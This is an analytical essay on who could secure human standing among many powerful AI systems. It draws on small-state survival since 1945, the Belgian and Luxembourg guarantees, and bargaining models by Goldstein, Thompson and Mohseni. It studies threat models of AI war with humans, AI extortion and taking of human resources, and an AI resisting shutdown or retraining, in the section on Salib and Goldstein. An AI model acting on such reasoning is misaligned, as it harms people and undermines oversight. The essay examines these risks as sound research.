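# Who could guarantee human standing in a world of many powerful AI systems?

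## Small states, strong protectors and the question for humans

Political scientists have long asked how weak states survive among strong ones. Humans would face a similar question if many artificial intelligence (AI) systems became more capable than any person. What would lead those systems and their owners to respect human lives, property and self-government? A weak state can rely on its own army, allies, law, or a stronger power that wants it to survive. Humans would have rough equivalents of these options, and the history of small states since 1945 gives some evidence, by analogy, of how well each works.

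### The record since 1945

States used to disappear fairly often. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines "state death" as the formal loss of control over foreign policy to another state. By her count, one state disappeared every three years, on average, between 1816 and 1945, and about a quarter of all states in that period died violently. Typically an enemy army sacked the capital, the victor annexed the territory, and the government could no longer act for itself abroad. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now, so at the same risk per state, roughly one would disappear each year today.

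Fazal's statistical study, *State Death in the International System* (2004), tested whether a state's location between rivals raised its risk of death, controlling for power and alliances. She found that violent state death "virtually ceases after 1945", and that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, died significantly more often than others. Each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first, and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia partitioned Poland in this way between 1772 and 1795. Fazal also found that a state's own power was a poor predictor of whether it survived. This last result may be the most useful of the three for the comparison with humans, because it suggests that a weak state's fate depends heavily on what stronger states want and what they fear from one another.

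There are exceptions after 1945. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out. *Conquest Is Back* (RealClearWorld, 2025) notes that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was an outlier among recent violations because it aimed at an entire sovereign country. Strong states also kept interfering in weak ones without moving the borders. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 and installed a friendlier government, and Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978. Fazal classes some occupations as violent state deaths, including those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, although the United States claimed no territory in either country.

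States never stopped seizing small pieces of one another's land. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, assembled new data on attempts at conquest and found that attempts to take part of a state remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. Before 1945 a challenger often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Today a challenger is more likely to seize a small region, preferably one with few inhabitants and no garrison, and gamble that the other state will not fight over it. Altman's later book, *Taking Territory* (2026), describes the same decline in large conquests and persistence of small ones. This leaves a fairly narrow fact to explain, which is that states mostly stopped conquering entire states.

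### Two explanations

One explanation for the safety of small states is that a hegemon protected them. A hegemon is a state strong enough to set and enforce the main rules among states, and after 1945 the United States came close to that position, at least outside the Soviet sphere. It had finished its own territorial expansion decades earlier and came out of the war much stronger than its allies. Its leaders saw a ban on conquest as a way to keep the world stable, so they helped write the ban into the Charter of the United Nations and sometimes fought for it, most plainly over Kuwait. Fazal, in *State Death*, argues that the United States constrained would-be conquerors through the global norm it promoted, and Vanderbilt Law School, in *The Prohibition of Annexations is Foundational to the World Order*, likewise credits American security commitments. *Territorial conflicts on the world stage*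 describes Malcolm Anderson's variant, which credits both superpowers. In every version, some great power acted as a guarantor, a party able and willing to make others respect a weaker party's standing. If this is right, the safety of small states should rise and fall with the guarantor's strength and interest.

The other explanation is that states came to hold a norm against conquest as their own. *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (Zacher, 2001) traces how states' beliefs about using force to move the borders between them changed along with their behaviour, until the rule was that they should not. Fazal lists several reasons governments might obey such a rule: some have no territorial ambitions, some value stability, some fear punishment, and some, the only ones that need no policing, have absorbed the rule so deeply that breaking it has become inconceivable. Newly independent states had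 their own reasons to support the rule and wrote it into the founding documents of bodies such as the Organization of African Unity. African governments had inherited colonial borders that few would have chosen, and *Holding the World Together?* (Schultz, 2025) reports the standard account of why they kept them: once anyone started redrawing borders, every border on the continent would be open to challenge. If the norm explanation is right, a small state's safety can outlast any particular protector.

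Nobody has settled the dispute, partly because the same country did much to both write the rule and enforce it. Fazal gives weight to both explanations because she thinks norms need enforcement to survive. Altman's data are evidence against the norm explanation. If governments had come to regard taking land as wrong, small seizures should have declined along with large ones. Seizures of small, thinly populated places have not declined, and Altman concludes that the constraint is on aggression likely to start a war. But this is only weak evidence for the protector explanation, because nuclear weapons and the damage and expense of modern war could produce the same caution without a protector, and trade has made other countries' resources available without conquest.

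Other evidence favours rules. Lemke has studied "territorial contenders", groups that control territory without outside recognition as states. According to a review of his book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the sovereignty norm after 1945 appears to have lowered death rates more for these contenders than for sovereign states. This counts against the protector explanation if, as seems likely, few of the contenders had a great power's promise of protection. Schultz gives a reason to think that borders can last without outside enforcement once they are old enough. He estimates that 80 percent of neighbouring pairs of states either never had a territorial dispute or resolved their latest one at least twenty years ago, and new disputes become very rare after two decades of peace. American commitment to the old order has weakened lately, so the coming years may test all these views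 more harshly than the last eighty did.

If small states survived mainly because a dominant power wanted them to, then by the same reasoning people living among many AI systems stronger than themselves would need a guarantor too, and it makes sense to ask who could fill that role and what it would take. The need is less obvious if a norm against conquest better explains their survival, but a similar norm among AI systems might not protect people. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour "for actors with a given identity". States extended the rule against conquest to other states, and AI systems might likewise keep an equally strict rule among themselves without ever extending it to people.

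### What human standing is

European empires once behaved in that way. Goettlich (2025), in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, shows that between 1815 and 1914 these empires conquered no territory from one another's formally established colonies. In the same period they subjugated the peoples of Africa and Asia with great violence. Europeans justified the double standard by a notion of "civilisation" that excluded the colonised. The extensive law and restraint among the empires did nothing to protect the people who lived on the land.

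Human standing in a world with powerful AI is a secure and recognised claim of humans to their lives, property and self-government, which stronger parties respect as a matter of course. Recognition is the easiest part to overlook. Fazal describes how Britain signed treaties with Indian states from Sindh to Punjab. Many Indian leaders took these treaties as acknowledgement of their statehood, but Britain never opened diplomatic missions there, and that slight often preceded an invasion. A stronger party can sign agreements with a weaker one without recognising its standing.

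Standing is more than survival. Hungary remained a state after 1956, but under a government that Soviet troops had put in place. Standing also differs from welfare. AI systems could feed, house and cure everybody while deciding where each person lives and ignoring the result of every vote. Conversely, they might scrupulously respect people's property and elections while a new disease threatens to kill half the population. Those people would still be free and have full standing.

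Standing is also different from control over AI. Luxembourg does not control France, yet French governments respect its borders without Luxembourg having to insist. Humans might in principle have similar standing among AI systems that no human commands. Conversely, a ruler may have complete control over AI systems while the ruler's subjects have no standing at all. Proposals that aim only to keep "humans in control" of AI can therefore achieve that aim and still leave most people without a secure claim to anything.

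### Many systems, and two senses of alignment

A world of many powerful AI systems is one in which separate systems, under different owners or none, are similar enough in strength that no single one can overrule the rest. A developer can run one trained model as thousands of copies at once, which count as one party or as thousands depending on whether they act together. Some systems would far exceed human ability. The extreme case is superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of the companies at the forefront of AI expect current methods to keep producing gains, in which case superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, and that other researchers are more sceptical.

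The question is now practical because several parties are already building toward such systems, and no one has settled who is in charge of them. Segal describes AI as a contest between two dominant countries. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. As of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent. The field moves fast and these figures are already old, but they show more than one serious contender.

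Private companies build most AI systems. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. In late 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using Claude to support operations in Iran. Segal takes the episode as a sign that no stable balance exists between AI companies and the state.

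None of this guarantees that power will stay divided among many AI systems. Segal warns that if AI systems become good at improving AI, the leaders could pull so far ahead that the countries behind them never catch up. A large enough lead for one developer would replace many comparable systems with something closer to a single ruler.

Whether any of these systems could protect people depends partly on what its makers have aligned it to, since "alignment" can mean two different things. An AI aligned to instructions reliably does what its controllers intend, whatever that is, while an AI aligned to values acts on goals that include the good of humans, whoever gives the orders. If a government ordered its AI to strip a minority of its property, the first kind would comply and the second would refuse. But the independence that lets an AI refuse would also let it override people who were in the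 right whenever its values contained a mistake. Alignment to instructions, for its part, would not have resolved the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was about whose wishes should prevail.

Four candidates for the role of guarantor follow from these possibilities.

- A single dominant aligned AI, stronger than all its rivals together, could forbid attacks on humans much as a hegemon forbids conquest.
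- A coalition of human-aligned systems would consist of several separate AI systems that each protect humans and act together against any that does not.
- Defensive AI under human control would detect, block or repair attacks by other AI systems or their users, with people keeping the authority over it.
- Enforced treaties would bind governments, and through them the developers and owners of AI, to limits that the parties can verify and are prepared to punish one another for breaking.

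## Do humans need a guarantor at all?

The argument for a guarantor has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Weak states survived after 1945 because a strong state protected them.
2. Among many powerful AI systems, humans would be the weak party.
3. What a weak party cannot secure by its own strength, a stronger party must secure for it.
4. So humans need a guarantor.

Premises 2 and 3 are enough for the conclusion. Premise 1 is only evidence for premise 3, and it is disputed. Someone who thinks norms or nuclear weapons kept small states safe can still accept the conclusion, but will want another reason to believe that only the strong can protect the weak.

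### Would humans be the weak party?

Premise 2 is a forecast without a date. People still own the data centres, power stations and chip factories that AI systems depend on, and can usually switch the systems off. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers a later stage, when AI systems have roughly as much power as humans and their goals conflict with human goals. He thinks war is a serious risk at that stage, when neither side is clearly weaker.

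Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, in which two sides divide a pot worth 1. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning everything, and fighting would destroy a fifth of the pot. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, and both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each at least 0.4. But if each side puts its own chance of winning at 70 percent, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, and no split can satisfy both because the pot is worth only 1. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and both sides would have reason to bluff. He also expects AI to gain power quickly. Humans might then prefer to fight early because they would foresee worse terms later, and AI systems that foresaw this might strike first.

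If AI keeps improving past that stage, premise 2 becomes hard to deny, and peace alone is no longer worth much to humans. If the AI side has a 99 percent chance of victory in the same model, humans can expect only 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 of the pot from war, so they do better to accept a peaceful settlement that leaves them 1 percent. Goldstein does not apply the model to the most extreme gaps in power, where the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting, just as people step on an ant-hill without negotiating with the ants.

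If AI systems remain obedient tools, everyone is weak except the people who command them, so premise 2 still holds for most humans.

### Where the analogy with states breaks

Even states as different in size as France and Luxembourg both have citizens, cities and borders, and each knows what it would mean to lose them. Goldstein argues that such similarities help keep wars limited. He uses the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a conspicuous stopping place, such as a coastline, that each side expects the other to respect even if they have never discussed it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights a limited war while the other fights a total one gets nothing, so restraint makes sense only for a side that expects restraint in return. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, in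 which case offering to spare their cities if they spare ours would be meaningless.

Trade also gives states less reason to invade one another. Humans can count on this protection only as long as they have something to sell that AI systems would buy.

States can also come back after being conquered. Iraq held Kuwait for about seven months. Poland disappeared in 1795 and returned in 1918. In both cases the people survived and their conquerors could be beaten. A protector of small states can therefore arrive late and still restore them, but a protector of humans might have no later opportunity, since nobody can restore an extinct population and an AI with total surveillance and no rivals might never lose power.

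These three differences leave humans in a worse position than Luxembourg, but a fourth helps them. People are building the AI systems and can try to give them goals that include the good of humans, whereas Luxembourg had no part in deciding what France would want. If people succeeded with every powerful system, humans would not need a protector. Premise 3 matters if they succeed with only some systems, or with none.

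### Thompson's case against premise 3

Premise 3 assumes that the strong leave the weak alone only when someone stronger makes them. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that self-interest can often restrain the strong too. He grants that a superintelligence would be acquisitive, indifferent to human welfare and much stronger than humans. His example is an AI that needs zinc to make paperclips and can either buy it from the humans who own it or steal it.

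Thompson begins with a benchmark in which governments can still punish theft, for instance by fining the AI or capping its electricity and computing power. The AI likes unpunished theft best, then trade, then punished theft. It moves first, so it has to predict what humans will do if it steals. They will punish the theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by putting up with it. If they would lose 10 from the theft of their zinc and 4 from punishing it, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc. If they would lose 15 from punishing it, the AI steals. This is consistent with premise 3, because humans are protecting themselves by their own strength. He then takes that strength away and looks for substitutes.

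One substitute for a guarantor is the ability to leave for a rival AI. Suppose several equally strong AIs each control an area, and people can move their production from one area to another. An AI that takes everything drives its producers away. It may do better by skimming, which means taking little enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

If people cannot leave because the AIs collude or one dominates, a monopolist's stake in human output can still protect them. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats. A ruler who expects to collect from the same subjects for decades wants them to stay productive, so he taxes them instead of taking everything they have. Thompson expects humans to remain worth taxing even if the AI could mine zinc better than they can, because it would have more valuable uses for its computing power.

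The same condition covers skimming and taxing. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year if it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets every year if it only taxes. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value the AI puts on a gain next year relative to the same gain today. Taxing for ever is worth T + δT + δ²T and so on, which adds up to T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S now and s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes if

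T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is what the AI gains this year by stealing, and the left-hand side is the discounted output it loses next year as a result. With S = 100, T = 20 and s = 5, the condition is 95δ ≥ 80, so δ must be at least about 0.84. An AI with δ = 0.9 gets 200 from taxing and 145 from stealing, so it taxes. One with δ = 0.8 gets 100 from taxing and 120 from stealing, so it steals.

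Thompson thinks a superintelligence would easily be patient enough, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He warns that researchers who hope to make AI safer by giving it short-term goals could make a powerful AI more predatory. But patience depends on security as well as lifespan, so rivalry between AIs gives each one a reason to steal, even though it also gives people somewhere to flee. If a rival has a one-in-five chance of seizing the territory each year, even an AI that values the future as much as the present should act as if δ were 0.8, and with these numbers it would steal.

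In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI of this insecure kind has one chance to take what humans have and no stake in what happens afterwards. People who expect to lose any surplus will produce only enough to live on, and the AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined. If it wants more, it has to pay in advance, and people then deliver because they gain nothing by defaulting. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Let E be the value of the purchased zinc to the AI, I the value of ignoring humans and doing something else, and β the discount factor for having to wait. The AI pays in advance if βE ≥ I. With I = 40 and E = 50, β must be at least 0.8.

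Thompson concludes that humans would lose everything only if they could not punish the AI, they could not leave, and the AI was impatient. This is a good argument against the view that a powerful misaligned AI would certainly destroy humanity, but a much weaker one against needing a guarantor, because most of the humans in these models survive without standing. The monopolist's subjects pay taxes, get nothing in return and have no say in the rate. Thompson accepts that the same logic covers slavery, with the AI as a "rational slave-owner" that feeds, heals and educates its workers for as long as it benefits from doing so. He also suggests that an AI might bind itself to a fixed tax schedule or to due process to encourage production. That would be closer to standing, but it would last only while the AI valued the extra production more than its freedom to take what it wants.

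All of his substitutes also require people to make something the AI wants and cannot get more easily without them. In the worked example, s is only 5 because the AI gets little from the land once people stop working it. If it could instead bring in its own machines and get 30 a year, the condition would become 70δ ≥ 80, which no amount of patience can satisfy because δ cannot exceed 1. Credit fails in a similar way, because an AI that can supply itself does nearly as well by ignoring humans as by buying from them.

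### Mohseni's reply

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how much an AI must need humans before exchange can protect them. He divides one unit of resources between humans, who get a share x, and an AI, which gets the rest. His benchmark is the position of humans before AI, when they had all the resources but less productive technology. Let m be the factor by which AI has since raised the productivity of resources in human hands. (Mohseni's own letter for this factor is s.) In the formula that he uses for calculations, the human payoff is

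u(x) = 1 − e^(−mx).

Before AI, x and m were both 1, so the payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Humans match that payoff when mx = 1, so the share they need, x_h, is 1/m. If AI makes the resources humans hold 20 times more productive, humans need only 5 percent of all resources to be as well off as before.

Whether an AI that cares nothing for humans would leave them that 5 percent depends on its independence, θ, the fraction of its full output that it could still produce without human labour, institutions or infrastructure. Say that its full output is 100 and θ is 0.9. Alone it produces 90. If it cooperates and leaves humans 5 percent of the resources, it produces 95, so cooperation pays. If θ is 0.97, it produces 97 alone, and the same deal is now a loss. In general the AI gains only from deals that give humans a share below 1 − θ. Exchange can keep humans at their old level only if x_h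 is below 1 − θ, which here means that θ must be below 0.95. (This assumes that 5 percent is also enough to keep human labour and institutions running. If they need 10 percent, the limit falls to 0.90.)

This condition does not depend on the AI's capability. A system a thousand times more capable gains a thousand times more from both cooperating and acting alone, so the comparison comes out the same. However capable an AI is, it has a reason to pay people while it needs them to build its chips, and no such reason if it can manage without them.

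Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, also find that AI's dependence on people protects them only for a time. In their model, AI systems that share the same weights and infrastructure can fail together, and people help to restore them. If people favour the systems that have helped them, being helpful improves a system's chances of being restored. That advantage disappears once AI can restore itself well enough, or if people cannot tell which systems were helpful. Checking also takes effort, and people who don't check still share the benefits. But if AI cannot restore itself at all, it never drives the human population to zero in this model, because its own numbers fall when there are fewer people to repair it.

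Humans may have a second source of leverage, which is the ability to do damage. Mohseni writes γ for the output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output. Going it alone is then worth only θ − γ to the AI, so it will accept a human share of anything below 1 − θ + γ. At full independence (θ = 1), humans can hold on to x_h only if γ is larger than x_h. In the example they must be able to impose a cost above 5 percent of the AI's output. The thresholds for other levels of productivity follow directly:

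| Productivity of resources in human hands (m) | Share humans need (x_h) | Exchange can suffice while θ is below | Cost humans must be able to impose at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | above 33% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.95 | above 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 | above 1% |

In this table, humans need less leverage as they become richer per unit of resources. But growth in the AI's output reduces the leverage they have. If sabotage could destroy 10 units of the AI's yearly output of 100, γ is 10 percent. If output rises to 1,000 and the possible damage stays at 10, γ falls to 1 percent. An AI held back only by threats would also have a reason to disarm the people making them, because it would be better off without those people.

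These thresholds mark what is possible, but humans may get less. Mohseni shows that as the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, humans end up with either what they would have if bargaining failed or the least the AI must give them to keep them working, whichever is larger. If m = 20 again and 2 percent of resources is enough to keep people working, their payoff at that share is about 0.33, roughly half of what they had before AI. If a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with half their old payoff, or 0.32, they accept the 2 percent. The agreement is peaceful and voluntary, but they are worse off than if AI had never existed. Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of settings. A deal that would benefit both sides was possible in 62 percent of them, but the bargaining produced one in only 37 percent. He cautions that these percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are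 not probabilities.

Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. If new jobs that only people can do keep appearing, θ may never approach 1, and Thompson's protections could last. The benchmark also falls short of standing, because people could receive their 5 percent every year and still have no vote. So Mohseni's thresholds are, if anything, too lenient to secure human standing.

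Once leverage is gone, only the AI's own concern for people can keep them at their old level. Mohseni represents that concern by α, the weight that the AI puts on the human payoff, with 1 − α on its own output. This is close to alignment to values. Let κ be the AI's output per unit of resources. Leaving humans the share x_h costs the AI κx_h in output and gives humans a payoff of 0.63, so at full independence the weight must be at least

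κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63).

With x_h at 5 percent, this is 0.44 when κ is 10, 0.89 when κ is 100 and 0.99 when κ is 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs, but the value rises towards 1 as κ grows whatever the units. That rise depends on a disputed assumption about what AI systems want.

### Would an independent AI want what humans have?

The assumption, which Mohseni calls insatiable goals, is that as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from one more unit of resources grows without limit relative to what humans would get from the same unit. The usual argument for it is that more land, energy and computing power help with almost any open-ended goal. But an AI could also have a goal that it can finish or that needs few resources. And if human productivity grows as fast as AI capability, the required weight stops rising. It stays at 0.89 when κ rises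 to 1,000 and m to 200. Mohseni accepts that the assumption could be false, and nobody knows what goals future systems will have.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom* and the discussion below it, Barnett (2024) takes the more hopeful view that an AI that needs nothing from humans also has little reason to harm them. He points out that most people today never find hunter-gatherers in the way of their plans, because hunter-gatherers control so little. As a group loses influence, it becomes easier to destroy, but there is also less reason to destroy it. He considers a comparison with wild animals, which people kill without ill will when they clear forests, but doubts that AI would treat humans that way.

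Hunter-gatherers are a less reassuring example than he suggests. Farmers and colonists took a great deal of their land, usually because they wanted it. Mohseni grants Barnett's point for an AI that can get everything it wants without touching anything humans have, since humans then lose nothing if bargaining fails. But an AI could also ruin people by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who is generally optimistic about human jobs but says that if energy can be turned into computing power, starving humans to make more AI could be profitable. Thompson suggests that humans could bribe an indifferent AI to stop doing accidental harm. That works only if humans own something the AI wants, which also gives the AI a motive to take it.

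A critic in the comments under *Consider granting AIs freedom* raised the problem of extortion. AI systems do not fall ill, so some of them might gain from a pandemic. Both sides would prefer a bargain to the pandemic, but that bargain would be a ransom, and another AI could demand a larger one five minutes later. Barnett replied that even then humans would probably be better off than if AI had never existed, because AI would make the whole economy so much larger, and that they could still expect a comfortable retirement. He acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view. Mohseni's result on bargaining power is a direct objection, since a larger economy does not determine who gets the wealth. A comfortable retirement also would not guarantee that humans govern themselves. Mohseni shows that if people also value the ability to correct AI, they need AI to care about them to some degree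 even if its goals are modest, because correction would interfere with those goals.

### Legal rights for AI systems

If trade protects people, law might strengthen the protection by giving AI systems more to lose. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from current law, which treats AI systems as property. A company whose AI shares 40 percent of its goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent, so it will switch off or retrain the first. A capable AI that foresees this has reason to resist, and humans who foresee the resistance have reason to act sooner. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

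They argue that two obvious legal remedies would fail. Threatening AI systems with punishment adds little, since a system that already expects to be switched off has little more to fear. A right not to be switched off would be hard for AI systems to trust, because it takes from humans whatever it gives to AI, and humans may regret granting it as AI grows stronger.

They propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations can. A contract to keep the peace between humans and AI would be useless, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. Ordinary contracts are enforceable because each one is small. Humans could promise computing power in return for a cancer treatment, for example, and billions of such deals could make continued peace worth more to both sides than victory. Barnett supports similar rights for the further reason that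 an AI able to pursue its goals openly has less reason to hide them.

The proposal seems most useful at the stage Goldstein describes, when neither side could be sure of winning and each has something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect that stage to last longer than many people think, because humans may keep a comparative advantage in some work even after AI becomes better at every task. Humans have a comparative advantage in work when they give up less by doing it than AI would. Mohseni replies that this shows only that humans add something, and that to stay at their old level they must add more than the share they need. He also notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

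Another hope is that AI systems would respect human property in order to protect their own. Mohseni attributes a view like this to the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that a law accepted by all parties matters more than shared values, and that humans could live on income from what they own. But property law among AI systems might not protect humans. Between 1815 and 1914, European empires refrained from conquering one another's established colonies, but this restraint did not protect the colonised. If the law still protects humans after they have lost their leverage, either the AI systems obey it voluntarily or someone strong enough is enforcing it and is therefore a guarantor.

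### When a guarantor is needed

Premise 3 is therefore too strong as it stands. A weak party can be safe without a protector if the strong depend on it, fear what it can do to them, want nothing that it has, or care about it. Humans need a guarantor when all of these fail for the same AI system, or for the people who direct it:

- Human leverage is too small. In Mohseni's terms, 1 − θ + γ has fallen to x_h or below, which is 5 percent in the worked example.
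- The system has a use for something that people hold, or a reason to stop them governing themselves.
- It is not aligned to values strongly enough to hold back anyway.

A single such system is enough if it can act on its own, however well the others behave. Mohseni argues that competition would favour systems that keep more for themselves. Many people could need protection long before humanity as a whole loses its leverage, because that leverage may belong to the few who control the chips.

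## What makes a guarantee hold

When people cannot stop a hostile AI system by themselves, a guarantor can protect them by changing what that system expects from an attack. Let G be what the attacker gains if nobody stops it, L what it loses if the guarantor does, and p the attacker's own estimate of the chance that the guarantor steps in and wins. An attack is then worth (1 − p)G − pL, so the attacker holds back when

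p > G/(G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 30, p has to be above 0.25. If the attacker has little to lose, say L = 2, p has to be above 0.83.

### Five tests

To estimate p, an attacker has to judge whether the guarantor can win, whether it will still be willing to fight when the time comes, and whether it will arrive soon enough to matter. A guarantor that would act can still fail if the attacker doubts that it would. The formula also assumes that the guarantor itself won't attack. An AI can pass or fail these five tests, just as a state can.

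1. Strength: the guarantor can defeat any likely attacker, or group of attackers. A state needs forces that can reach the place it protects. An AI needs enough computing power, skill and access to physical systems to stop the rivals it faces at the time, which may be much better than the ones its makers had in mind.
2. A lasting motive: when the attack comes, the guarantor still prefers acting to standing aside, at whatever acting then costs. In a state the motive has to survive changes of government. In an AI it has to survive retraining, copying and new orders.
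3. A promise others believe: likely attackers expect the guarantor to act. They can judge a state by its treaties, its record and where it keeps its troops. To judge an AI they need some way to check what it will do other than asking it.
4. Action in time: the guarantor notices the attack and stops it before the harm becomes permanent. A state may have weeks. An AI may have far less.
5. Restraint: the guarantor does not take from the people it protects what it is supposed to keep safe, and something more dependable than its present good intentions keeps it from doing so.

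### Belgium and Luxembourg

Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, and Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia met in London to settle its future. *The Neutrality of Belgium* (Fuehr, 1915), a book otherwise hostile to Britain, reprints a draft of January 1831 in which the five powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality and "the integrity and inviolability of its territory". The final wording, in Article 7 of the *Treaty of London, 1839*, was plainer: Belgium "shall form an Independent and perpetually Neutral State". A separate clause placed the settlement under the five powers' guarantee.

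The Earl of Derby, a later British prime minister, called this a "several" guarantee, one that obliges each party to do its utmost on its own. Even such a guarantee left a lot to the guarantors' discretion. According to Hansard, Derby told the House of Lords that when Belgium asked the powers in 1832 to enforce an earlier version of the same terms, Prussia, Russia and Austria declined to use force. France and Britain went ahead without them.

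When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain signed a new treaty with each side instead of relying on the old one. In these treaties, including the *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia* (The London Gazette), it promised to help defend Belgium against whichever of them invaded it. Neither country invaded. In July 1914 the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, asked France and Germany whether they would respect Belgian neutrality. France said yes. The German foreign secretary doubted that he could answer, because a reply might reveal part of Germany's campaign plan. Germany sent Belgium an ultimatum on 2 August. The next afternoon Grey told the House of Commons that Britain had "taken no engagement yet" to send an army abroad (Hansard, 1914). German troops crossed the Belgian border on 4 August.

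The guarantee worked in 1870 because each side knew that entering Belgium would give its enemy an ally. It failed in 1914 because Germany's war plan depended on getting through Belgium fast, so G was large, and German planners expected little from Britain's small army in a short war, so L looked small. A clearer British promise might not have changed their minds.

Britain went to war over its own interests as well as the treaty. Grey quoted William Gladstone, prime minister in 1870, who had refused to accept that a guarantee binds every party regardless of its situation when the time comes to act. Grey then argued that if Belgium fell, Holland and Denmark might follow, and one power would dominate the coast opposite Britain. A guarantor whose own safety is at stake has a reason to act that does not depend on how anyone interprets the guarantee.

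Britain declared war the day Germany invaded Belgium in 1914, so it was willing to honour its guarantee, but it could not act in time to prevent the occupation. By 23 August the Germans had forced the British and French armies out of Belgium (De Schaepdrijver, 2018, *Belgium*), and by late November they held 2,598 of its 2,636 municipalities. The invaders killed about 5,500 civilians. By the time Belgium recovered its independence in 1918, some 40,000 of its soldiers had died. Demographers add 78,665 deaths from higher mortality during the occupation, according to *War Losses (Belgium)* (Majerus, 2016).

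Belgium's reply to the ultimatum, quoted by The National Archives, mentioned the guarantee of the powers "including Prussia". Prussia was by then the leading state of the German Empire, so one of Belgium's guarantors was also its attacker.

In 1867, France and Prussia nearly went to war over Luxembourg. France had tried to buy it from the Dutch king, and Prussia had a garrison there. Prussia agreed to leave if the powers guaranteed the country's neutrality, which they put under their "collective guarantee" in the treaty of 11 May. A month later, Lord Stanley, the British foreign secretary, told the Commons that he took "collective" to mean that the signatories might have to act together, but that Britain would not have to make up for the others if they declined. According to Hansard, he called this a case of "limited liability" and thought it gave Britain a right to go to war, but not an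 obligation.

In the Lords, Lord Houghton objected that the only states likely to invade Luxembourg had signed the treaty. If a breach by one of them released the rest, the guarantee would lapse in the situation it was meant for. Derby replied that no single power had to fight for all the others. Earl Russell complained that people in Prussia were already saying that signing a treaty with England was useless. The Spectator's *The "Collective Guarantee"* had concluded within a week of the signing that the government's language suggested it did not sincerely intend to enforce the guarantee.

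Germany invaded Luxembourg on 2 August 1914. According to OUPblog, the French ambassador took a copy of the treaty guaranteeing Luxembourg's neutrality to Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, who told him that it was a "collective instrument" and that Germany's breach released Britain from it. 1914-1918-Online calls the guarantee clause "in essence, worthless", since France and Germany had both signed it. Luxembourg was isolated when the war ended and, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *First World War*, at risk of losing its independence.

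Calling the guarantee "worthless" is a little harsh. Stanley argued that without it the French and Prussian armies would have been face to face that summer, and he was probably right. Even an empty promise can get two rivals out of a crisis. But the guarantee could not protect against an attacker among the guarantors, because that attacker could withhold its consent. Any arrangement in which AI systems protect humans only if all of them agree would have the same flaw.

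### Budapest and Kuwait

Ukraine was in a similar position in 2014. On 5 December 1994 it had signed a memorandum in Budapest with Russia, the United States and Britain. The other three promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it, in return for Ukraine giving up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. The English text uses the term security "assurances" because American officials thought "guarantees" would imply a duty to fight. The signatories also agreed to consult one another if questions arose about the commitments, and to seek help for Ukraine from the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if someone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons.

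Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money and imposed sanctions, but did not send troops to fight, which they had never promised to do. How much Ukraine gave up in 1994 is debatable, since Moscow kept operational control of the warheads and Ukraine would have needed time and money to make them usable. But Ukraine exchanged whatever leverage it had for a promise that obliged no one to defend it.

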